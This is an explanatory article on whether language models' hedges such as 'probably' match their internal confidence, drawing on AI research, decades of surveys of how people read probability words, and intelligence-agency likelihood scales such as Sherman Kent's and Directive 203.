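# Do language models' verbal hedges faithfully express their internal uncertainty?

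## What it means for a hedge to match a model's uncertainty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from human writing to produce text in reply to a prompt. Some of their answers are wrong, and a reader who cannot check an answer must judge it mostly by its wording. That reader is likely to trust a flat statement more than one with "probably" or "I think" in it. Linguists call such words and phrases hedges because they weaken the commitment to a claim, and some papers on language models call them "epistemic markers". Researchers want to know whether these hedges reflect anything inside the model or are only a way of speaking it learned from human text.

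Suppose someone asks a model who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, a 1996 Dutch film. The model might answer "Alex van Warmerdam", "probably Alex van Warmerdam", or "I'm not sure, but I think it was Alex van Warmerdam". All three answers are correct, but they express different degrees of uncertainty. The faithful answer is the one that expresses as much uncertainty as the model has.

Whether a hedge is faithful depends on how firmly the model favours the name, not on what the film's credits say. If the model names van Warmerdam in nineteen out of twenty fresh attempts at the question, an answer with no hedge is faithful, and "I'm not sure" understates the model's confidence. If it names him fourteen times and gives other names the rest of the time, "probably" is about right. If it names him six times, only the most hesitant wording is faithful.

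The question is a real test item, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) report two answers to it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. When the prompt simply requested a short answer, the reply wrongly named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter, with no hedge. When the prompt included instructions to hedge if uncertain and a few worked examples, the reply correctly named van Warmerdam, but hedged with "probably".

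### Why asking again can change the answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the film question, it might give 0.65 to a token that begins "Alex", 0.2 to one that begins "Harold", and spread the rest over other tokens. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random choice is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked.

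Identical prompts can therefore produce contradictory answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes correctly names the G12C form of the KRAS protein and sometimes wrongly names the G12D form. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which removes the randomness. The uncertainty remains, but readers can't see it, because the reply reads the same whether its first token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.4.

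Not every difference between runs is a sign of doubt, though. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts because the load on a server changes how the hardware groups its sums, which changes the rounding. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is in New York City, so the two answers are worded differently but factually compatible.

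Estimating confidence from repeated answers therefore requires comparing their meanings. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. In 2024, Yona and colleagues used a looser test that treats answers as inconsistent only if they contradict each other, so "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are consistent. The choice matters because models often add unrequested detail, which looks like uncertainty under the stricter test.

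### The chain from model to reader

A hedge involves the model's internal confidence (how strongly it favours an answer), the words it writes, and the probability that a reader infers from those words. Yona and colleagues introduced decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording. Earlier work had sorted claims into hedged and unhedged, which grouped "I'm almost sure" with "I have no idea", although few readers would treat them as equivalent.

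A model's reply is faithful when the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's internal confidence in that claim. For example, a reply about Barack Obama might state flatly that he is a politician but put "I think" before his year of birth. That reply is faithful only if the model is correspondingly less confident about the year. A model can fail by hedging a claim it would repeat every time, or by stating flatly a claim it would contradict on the next run.

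A hedge may fail to match a model's uncertainty because the model's internal confidence is not one stable quantity, or because that confidence does not determine the wording. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost points. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed on more than a quarter of those same questions when they had the option. The number and the verbal label should express the same thing, but their rank correlation was only 0.13.

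Readers can interpret the same hedge differently. One might take "probably" to mean 60 per cent and another 80. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) warn that a missing hedge can also mislead, because people rely heavily on expressions of doubt and may trust an answer without any more than they should.

Faithfulness compares a model's internal confidence with the confidence its words convey to a reader, so a low score is ambiguous. The model's hedges may follow its confidence but carry unusual meanings, with "perhaps" regularly attached to answers that hardly ever change. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences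 that contained it. The averages held up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset but less well on other datasets. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so even a reader who knew them would not learn much about the model's confidence from its choice of hedge.

### Faithful is not the same as right

The definitions so far do not depend on whether a model's claims are true, but two older measures do. Factual calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true, so 70 per cent of the claims a model makes at "70 per cent sure" should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual score for discrimination, AUROC, as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn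 wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

Three invented models show how these properties come apart. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Invented model | Confidence its wording conveys | Internal confidence | Right answers | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.6 on every question | 1.0 on 50 questions, 0.2 on 50 | 50 of 50, then 10 of 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
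| Firm | 1.0 on every question | 1.0 on every question | 60 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inflated | 1.0 on 50 questions, 0.6 on 50 | 0.8 on 50 questions, 0.4 on 50 | 40 of 50, then 20 of 50 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.8 |

(Faithfulness here is one minus the average gap between the wording and internal confidence.)

Uniform attaches "I'm 60 per cent sure" to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its hedges are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a reader decide which answers to check. The model's internal confidence would help, because it separates right answers from wrong ones rather well. The hedges leave out that information, and they differ from the internal figure by 0.4 on every question.

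Firm gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, and it never hedges. On 40 questions, that answer is false because Firm has learned something false. These answers are still faithful, because their lack of hedging matches their consistency, so a perfect faithfulness score does not protect readers from them.

Inflated overstates its confidence by 0.2 on every answer, but its more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would make it both calibrated and faithful without changing its discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidence scores, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

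Real models resemble all three. Ghosh and colleagues found a pattern close to Uniform. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28 per cent right, rescaled verbal confidence had about half the calibration error of a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers. Its error was lower because it stayed near the average success rate, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, looks like Inflated in the data that Steyvers and Peters present. Its discrimination on multiple-choice questions was 0.78, and its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

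Errors like Firm's are common too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 fresh samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of fully consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. On the consistent errors, detectors that rely on disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on questions whose answers the model otherwise had available, and found that the model made between 9 and 43 per cent of them with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

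Yona and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons to aim for faithfulness and not just calibration. If a model cannot tell its true claims from its false ones, calibration pushes it towards using the same hedge on everything. Calibration would also require a model that has thoroughly learned a conspiracy theory to write "I think, but I'm really not sure" about a claim it would repeat every time, which would misreport its own state. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that faithfulness is more attainable because the confidence and the words that have to match are both in the model or its output, whereas matching the outside world takes knowledge that the model may not have.

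Discrimination still matters, though the argument about feasibility is a good one. The same paper simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and a discrimination of 0.71, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that the paper reports as typical for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52 per cent of its correct ones. Faithful hedges would let it keep those answers and mark them as doubtful, but the reader would still face many doubtful answers and be unable to tell which of them were correct, as many would be.

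### Rival readings of "internal"

Faithfulness needs a number for internal confidence, and researchers get it in three ways.

- **Repeated answers:** the researcher asks the same question many times and takes the share of replies that do not contradict the answer given, which is its sampling consistency.
- **Token probabilities:** the researcher reads off how much probability the model put on the words it wrote, or on "true" when asked whether its answer is true.
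- **Activations:** the researcher takes the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes the text, and estimates confidence from patterns in them.

Measuring uncertainty by sampling consistency requires no access to the model's workings. Steyvers and Peters point to a parallel in psychology, a theory that a person's sense of certainty comes from agreement among the candidate answers that come to mind. Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cautions that a token score need not be a probability of being correct. Activations might hold information that never reaches the text, but someone has to decide what counts as confidence in them.

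The choice among the three measures matters because they disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied one measure of each kind to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Over whole chains, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure from token probabilities and only 0.10 with sampling consistency. The same text can therefore look fairly faithful or hardly faithful at all, depending on the measure. The higher correlation may arise partly because token probabilities closely track the wording of the text, which includes the hedges. In practice, internal confidence is always estimated by a particular method, and a verdict on faithfulness applies to that method. The verdict does not depend on whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

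Different kinds of evidence also bear on different links in the chain from a model's confidence to its wording to the reader. Surveys of what people mean by "likely", and trials of the standard terms that intelligence agencies prescribe, concern the step from wording to reader and involve no model. Having a model translate hedges into numbers shows how it interprets the words, but not whether its own hedges depend on its confidence. Repeated sampling compares the two ends of the chain. Researchers study activations to look for the confidence itself and its influence on the wording, and they use training experiments to try to strengthen that influence. Only studies with human readers show how people respond to a model's hedges.

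## Surveys of the numbers people attach to probability words

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told US policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

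Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that each had a somewhat different figure, ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. They had worked on the estimate together and believed they agreed, but they had agreed only on the wording. Kent found this even more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

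### Sixty years of asking for a number

Most research on probability words is about how readers interpret them. Researchers show people a phrase, ask what percentage it stands for, and compare the answers. These surveys measure decisiveness, as defined in the previous section.

The CIA ran an early survey in the 1960s, which prompted Kent to write up the Yugoslav episode. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions and offered values from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, plus "Not Applicable" for anyone who thought no number fit. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 per cent of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20 per cent of people chose "Not Applicable". Sixteen expressions met both conditions, including "almost certainly",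 "probably", "likely" and "unlikely". "Possibly", "might", "believe" and "serious possibility" did not. The most common answer for "serious possibility" was 60 per cent among analysts and 70 per cent among policy officers, and only about half of each group answered within 10 points of their group's figure.

A smaller survey gave 23 NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, whole sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and changed only the qualifier. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) reports that the officers reached a consensus on some words but differed widely on others.

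Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider later surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about the NATO phrases. Studies of language models use the results as a standard for how humans read hedges. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives the median and the range of the middle half of the answers for each of 17 phrases, which do not include "possible". The questions were about rain, such as what probability respondents would infer if someone told them that rain the next day was "likely", according to the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*. About 86 per cent of the answers ended in 0 or 5, so people were choosing from a coarse scale.

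The Mauboussins surveyed 1,700 people online. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, reports that 90 per cent of the answers for "likely" lay between 55 and 90 per cent. For "real possibility", 90 per cent of the answers lay between 20 and 80 per cent, the same range Kent found on his board.

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly between studies, even though occupations, instructions and question formats differed. The paper also found that "very" roughly halves the distance between a word's value and the nearer end of the scale. A later compilation of human surveys, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), lists a 1967 study that put "likely" at 72 per cent. From that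 value, the rule predicts 86 for "very likely", and the pooled average is 85. From the pooled average of 20 for "unlikely", the rule predicts 10 for "very unlikely", and the figure is 12.

| Word | Analysts, Wark: most common answer (share within 10 points) | Policy officers, same survey | University of Illinois: median (middle half of answers) | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90 (99%) | 90 (94%) | 95 (90–98) | |
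| Likely | 70 (83%) | not asked | 70 (65–75) | 90% of answers between 55 and 90 (Collins) |
| Possible | 50 (53%) | 50 (51%) | not asked | pooled mean 46 (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*) |
| Unlikely | 20 (80%) | 20 (79%) | 20 (10–30) | pooled mean 20 (same source) |

(All figures are percentages. The CIA questionnaire had "almost certainly" and "possibly".)

The typical readings have hardly changed. American students in 2019 gave "likely" and "unlikely" about the same numbers as CIA analysts had more than fifty years earlier. But individuals can disagree a lot even when the average is stable, and a writer usually has a particular reader, whose interpretation may be anywhere in the range. If one reader takes "likely" as 55 per cent and another as 90, a model that is 70 per cent confident and writes "likely" has understated its confidence to the first and overstated it to the second. A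 faithfulness score that uses the median reading misses both errors. A gap of 10 points between a model's confidence and the median reading of its hedge is also smaller than many of the gaps between readers.

### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had already described two. In the first, "possible" covers everything that is neither certain nor ruled out. If ten horses are in the starting gate, it is possible that any of them will win, however poor its chances. Used this way, the word gives no odds, and Kent wanted analysts to keep it for cases where they could not estimate any. The second meaning comes from everyday speech, where "possible" is often the last term in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a probability somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 per cent.

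When a survey requires a number for "possible", people with the everyday meaning in mind give a low one. People with the first meaning in mind have no good answer, and many probably choose the middle of the scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes this pattern in its review of earlier work, where answers for "possible" vary more than those for any other common expression, with some near zero and others near fifty.

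Wark's method may have exaggerated how many analysts favoured middle figures. When someone marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their mean, so a person who thought "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent was recorded as answering 50. Although 50 is the most common answer for "possibly" in the table, this doesn't show that analysts took the word to mean an even chance. Averages have a similar problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models put uncertainty into words, reports an average of 42 per cent for "possible" within a range of 17 to 89. An average like that can arise even if few readers think the word means about 42 per cent.

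### Negative words

"Unlikely" is further from an even chance than "likely" is. In the table, "likely" is 20 points above 50% and "unlikely" is 30 points below it. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz) also found that the positive word was closer to 50% in most pairs of this kind.

Readers also seem to agree less about negative words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had meant. The experiment mainly tested the effect of printing official numbers beside the words. The standard deviation of the answers was about 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely" and about 21 for "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

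Wintle and colleagues offer two explanations. A positive phrase makes readers think of reasons why the event would happen, whereas a negative phrase makes them think about it not happening but names no alternative, so they have less to base an estimate on. People may also have less practice with unlikely events, because they notice things that happen more than things that don't.

Mistakes by respondents may also explain why answers vary more for negative words. One respondent in the Illinois data put "almost certain" at 10 per cent and "highly likely" at 90, which looks like a slip. "Unlikely" is prone to this kind of mistake because a reader can easily give the probability that the event will *not* happen, and a few answers of 80 instead of 20 would inflate the standard deviation. The difference between negative and positive words is less consistent in measures that ignore extreme answers.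 The middle half of the Illinois answers spans 20 points for "unlikely" and 10 for "likely", but only 5 for "highly unlikely" and 15 for "highly likely". Negative words are less precise in some surveys, but in the CIA survey analysts agreed almost as well on "unlikely" as on "likely".

### One person's range and differences between people

Two people may give different numbers for "probably" because they understand the word differently, or because it covers a range of probabilities for each of them and they picked different points in that range. A survey that records one number per person cannot distinguish these explanations. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) set out to measure the width of the range directly. They treated a word's meaning for one person as a membership function, which scores every probability from 0 (the word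 does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly).

The researchers found the scores by showing people pairs of spinners (discs with a coloured sector and a pointer) and asking which spinner the word described better, and by how much. Suppose someone's scores for "probably" are 0.2 for a probability of 0.5, 0.8 for 0.6, 1 for 0.7, 0.5 for 0.8, and zero elsewhere. The word fits 0.7 best, and the average weighted by the scores is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 2.5, or about 0.67. An ordinary survey would record only "70", and not that this person would also accept "probably" for a 60 per cent chance.

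Most probability words cover a wide range of probabilities. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that when people gave a lower and an upper limit for each word, the median width was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". People also differ in which probabilities they think a word fits best. For about two thirds of people, "unlikely" fitted some low probability best and fitted less well on either side, but for a quarter it fitted better the closer the probability was to zero. The second group would presumably accept "unlikely" for a one-in-a-thousand event, which the first might call "almost impossible".

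*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) concludes from earlier studies that each person ranks probability phrases consistently and interprets them in much the same way over time, but that people differ greatly from one another, especially between 20 and 80 per cent. So a reader could in principle learn what a particular writer means by "probably". People are less consistent when they have to produce the phrases themselves. In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 20 people labelled spinners showing 11 different probabilities and used 111 different phrases. For about half of the phrases, the probabilities varied more within one person's use of the phrase than between people.

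Kucharski released a newer dataset in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, with more than 150,000 judgments from over 5,000 people who took an online quiz. They put percentages on 19 phrases and also chose the stronger phrase in pairs such as "likely" and "probable", as Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase*. Having both kinds of answer should help to separate disagreement about what the words mean from carelessness, because someone who picks "likely" as the stronger phrase but gives "probable" the higher number has contradicted themselves.

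### What the event adds to the word

The number readers attach to a probability word also depends on what they already believe about the event. The US National Weather Service has a fixed code for rain forecasts, in which "chance" means 30 to 50 per cent. Wallsten and Budescu report that when researchers gave professional forecasters medical statements containing the same word, the forecasters read it as 39 per cent on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common. For life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare, they read it as 18 per cent.

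How people interpret a probability word also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the event is to begin with. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports an experiment in which students read matched forecasts of events that differed in prior probability. The base rate strongly affected how they interpreted neutral words such as "possible" and words for higher probabilities, but it had much less effect on words for low probabilities, such as "rarely". Readers seemed to average the word's meaning and the base rate in some way. If they do the same with a chatbot, "probably" will leave them more confident of a claim that already sounded plausible than of a surprising one, even if the model was equally confident of both.

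The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these phrases, although the evidence is more mixed. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study of medical scenarios in which readers inferred higher probabilities from the same phrase when the condition was more serious. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, so the effects of severity and base rate are hard to separate, and a study of cancer patients found that they read the phrases similarly whether the side effect was illness or death. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that later work controlling for base rates still found an effect of severity. One plausible reason is that a doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news as well as to express doubt, and a patient who suspects this will adjust the number upwards.

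Context can also increase disagreement, because people bring different beliefs about the event. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies, one with political forecasters and one with students, in which answers for most expressions varied more in a specific context than without one. Wark found that putting words into sentences from real intelligence reports moved the most common answer by no more than 10 points, but the other answers could still spread out. For "probably will", the share of analysts who answered within 10 points of the most common answer fell from 85 per cent to 71 per cent when the phrase appeared in a sentence about a country's economy. Surveys of isolated words, including the ones in the table, may therefore overstate how much readers agree.

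### Words with the same number and a different effect

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun argued that some phrases draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen, and others to the possibility that it won't. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that its success was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same probability.

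This is a problem for any measure of faithfulness that turns hedges into numbers. Such a measure could give the same score to "there is some possibility that the answer is 1912" and "it is quite uncertain that the answer is 1912", even though the first encourages readers to use the date and the second encourages them to look it up.

People also sometimes call an outcome "likely" when its probability is low. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) studied quantities that can take many values, such as costs. Standard scales suggest keeping "likely" for probabilities above 60 per cent, but people used the word for the most typical value even when that value had a low probability. Suppose a model gives one date in 30 per cent of its samples and many different dates in the rest. A person with the same uncertainty might well call the first date "likely", meaning that it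 is the best guess. If the model did so, a scoring method that treats "likely" as 70 per cent would count the answer as badly overconfident.

### What the speaker had in mind

A survey starts from the word, so it can't show what a speaker believed when choosing it. Spinner experiments come closer to showing this, because the researcher sets the probability and the speaker can see it. In two studies that Wallsten and Budescu cite, people who received a verbal forecast generally read it as closer to 50 per cent than the forecaster had intended. People may sense this, since in a survey of 442 students, 65 per cent preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70 per cent preferred to receive it in numbers.

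Outside the laboratory, no spinner sets the probability a speaker is describing, and the speaker may not have had one in mind. Kent complained that some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", liked phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" because they hinted at odds that the evidence could not support. A reader could still give a number for such a phrase in a survey.

Agreement among readers about what a language model's "probably" means would likewise not measure the model's own confidence. Kent learned what his colleagues had meant only by asking each of them, and two who had approved the same sentence gave figures of 20 and 80 per cent.

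## Official terms for likelihood in intelligence reports, and tests of them

After the confusion over the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, tried to give probability words fixed meanings. US and British intelligence agencies and the UN's climate panel later adopted scales that do this, and researchers have tested how well the scales work. A scale lets a writer look up the word for a given probability and lets a reader turn the word back into roughly the same number, but it cannot ensure that the number was the writer's honest estimate.

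### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent used a briefing on aerial photographs to show where intelligence reports need hedges. The briefer says an airfield has a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs show directly. The briefer then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. All the aircraft on it are military, but that evidence is circumstantial, and Kent thought it made about 90 per cent of the case. Last, the briefer says the country will "probably" lengthen the runway, which is harder to judge because the country's leaders may not have decided yet.

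Kent and Foster first listed 11 expressions and then attached odds to each one. They gave up on this list because the evidence rarely supported such fine distinctions, and words could not have conveyed them to readers anyway. On the second attempt they started from the odds and kept only five levels:

- almost certain: 93 per cent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 per cent, give or take about 12
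- chances about even: 50 per cent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 per cent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 per cent, give or take about 5

Kent left "possible" off this scale because he reserved it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. The first rule was that analysts must never modify the word, as they had in "serious possibility". The scale would also have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board, because members with such different odds in mind could not all have approved "probable".

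Some of Kent's colleagues, the "poets", thought the project was misguided because they believed that someone writing about speculative matters can communicate only in a general way. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". Kent sided with the "mathematicians", who wanted each word to stand for a range of odds. The poets' best argument was that many readers take in the general feel of a sentence and miss the exact odds, however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted that this was true but deplored it.

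The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo interpreters defined "possible" to mean that one explanation was more likely than the others. Kent would have used "probable" for that, and "almost certain" for what they called "probable".

The scale never became official. A few offices pinned it to the wall, and some people wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate, but others laughed at it or attacked it. Foster left early on, and Kent stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary. Kent also came to see a printed glossary as impractical, because using only five terms would have made the prose unbearably stiff and people kept introducing new synonyms. General Smith, who then headed the CIA, introduced "we believe", and drafters would not tell him it was against the rules.

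"We believe" caused a further problem, because Kent treated it as a synonym for "probable", or about 75 per cent. Taken literally, "we believe it likely" would then mean 75 per cent of 75 per cent, or about 56 per cent. Kent decided that "likely" alone should express the odds, because writers usually added "we believe" out of something like a "compulsion towards modesty". Anyone who scores a chatbot's "I think it's probably" also has to decide whether "I think" changes the odds.

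### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

US intelligence agencies continued for decades without a common scale for likelihood. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. It used "we assess" to introduce the claim that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again, and "we judge" for the claim that all the key parts of its biological weapons programme were active. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) point out that these verbs imply a claim is uncertain but more likely true than false, and give little further idea of how likely it is.

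The search for weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion of Iraq was unsuccessful. Clearer terms for likelihood would have shown policymakers how sure the analysts were, but would not have corrected the analysts' judgments. If the analysts were as sure as they sounded, their claims faithfully expressed their confidence even though the claims were false.

The estimate also gave confidence levels without defining them, according to a 2024 Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) study of such statements. By the study's account, this failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in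 2007. It required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels. The council that writes the national estimates still avoided numbers, explaining in 2007 that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues).

The 2015 version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, added a probability range for each likelihood term. An analyst who states a likelihood must choose from one of two sets of seven terms, one built around "likely" and the other around "probable". The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets, and an analyst who mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent, so it has no term for complete certainty. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 20 per cent could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

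To comply with the directive, analysts who use a term from the list should also explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or scarce, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should say what new evidence would change the level of uncertainty. Under the directive, clear wording is part of accuracy, because readers should receive the message the analyst intended.

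As of August 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community's website listed June 2023 as the date of the latest revision. The amendments since 2015 concern annual training and the ombuds, an official who handles complaints about bias and political pressure. They do not change the likelihood terms. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls for a scale that would be more useful to readers and easier for analysts to use.

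Other organisations divide the range differently. The table compares the US bands with the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used in 2015 and the terms of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho, Budescu and colleagues report the British scale in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and Wintle and colleagues list the panel's terms.

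| US terms (either set) | US band | UK Defence Intelligence, 2015 | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5 | Remote, highly unlikely: below 10 | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1 |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20 | No separate term | Very unlikely: below 10 |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45 | Unlikely, improbable: 15–20 | Unlikely: below 33 |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55 | Realistic possibility: 25–50 | More likely than not: above 50 |
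| **Likely / probable** | **55–80** | **Likely, probable: 55–70** | **Likely: above 66** |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95 | Very likely, highly probable: 75–85 | Very likely: above 90 |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99 | Almost certain: above 90 | Virtually certain: above 99 |

(All figures are percentages. Terms in the same row are not always equivalent.)

Only probabilities between 66 and 70 per cent count as "likely" on all three scales. A 60 per cent chance is "likely" to US and British analysts but only "more likely than not" to the climate panel. An 85 per cent chance is "likely" to the panel and "very likely" to the other two. The panel's "likely" has no upper limit, so it also covers 95 per cent, though the panel has a stronger term for that.

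The American and British terms differ most in tone at lower probabilities, where an American analyst would call a 40 per cent chance "unlikely" and a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". Like "quite uncertain" and "some possibility", the two phrases could lead readers to different decisions. Ho and colleagues were startled that such close allies disagreed on the range for every term.

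### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood, which describes the event, from analytic confidence, which describes how good the basis for the estimate is. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin toss, where most people would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. An analyst with one unreliable source might also put the chance of a coup at 50 per cent, but with low confidence. The difference matters to a reader deciding whether to wait for more information, because one good report could change the estimate for the coup a lot, while only evidence that the coin is biased would change the estimate for heads.

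The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, to keep the two distinct. In an invented example from the study that ODNI released, the analyst writes that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", then states in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate, and why.

The same study gives a second example that it calls nonsensical, in which the analyst says that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade but has low confidence in that judgment. The two scales are therefore not fully independent. An estimate near 50 per cent is compatible with any level of confidence, but one near 99 per cent needs strong evidence. The quality of the sources affects both ratings, and according to the study, this overlap is a main reason why analysts and readers confuse them.

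The confusion is old. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but soon stopped. After 2007 most agencies agreed on three levels of confidence (low, moderate and high) but not on how to choose between them. They all gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Analysts seem to have chosen "moderate" for most reports.

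Complaints from senior readers led to new guidance in 2013, which became the separate-sentence rule of the 2015 directive, but agencies were still issuing new instructions in late 2018. One analyst quoted in the study thought the agencies were trying to fit ideas that needed at least two scales onto one. The study calls for a debate on whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone. Its evidence comes from documents, which show that the instructions conflicted and that readers complained, but not how often analysts confused the two scales.

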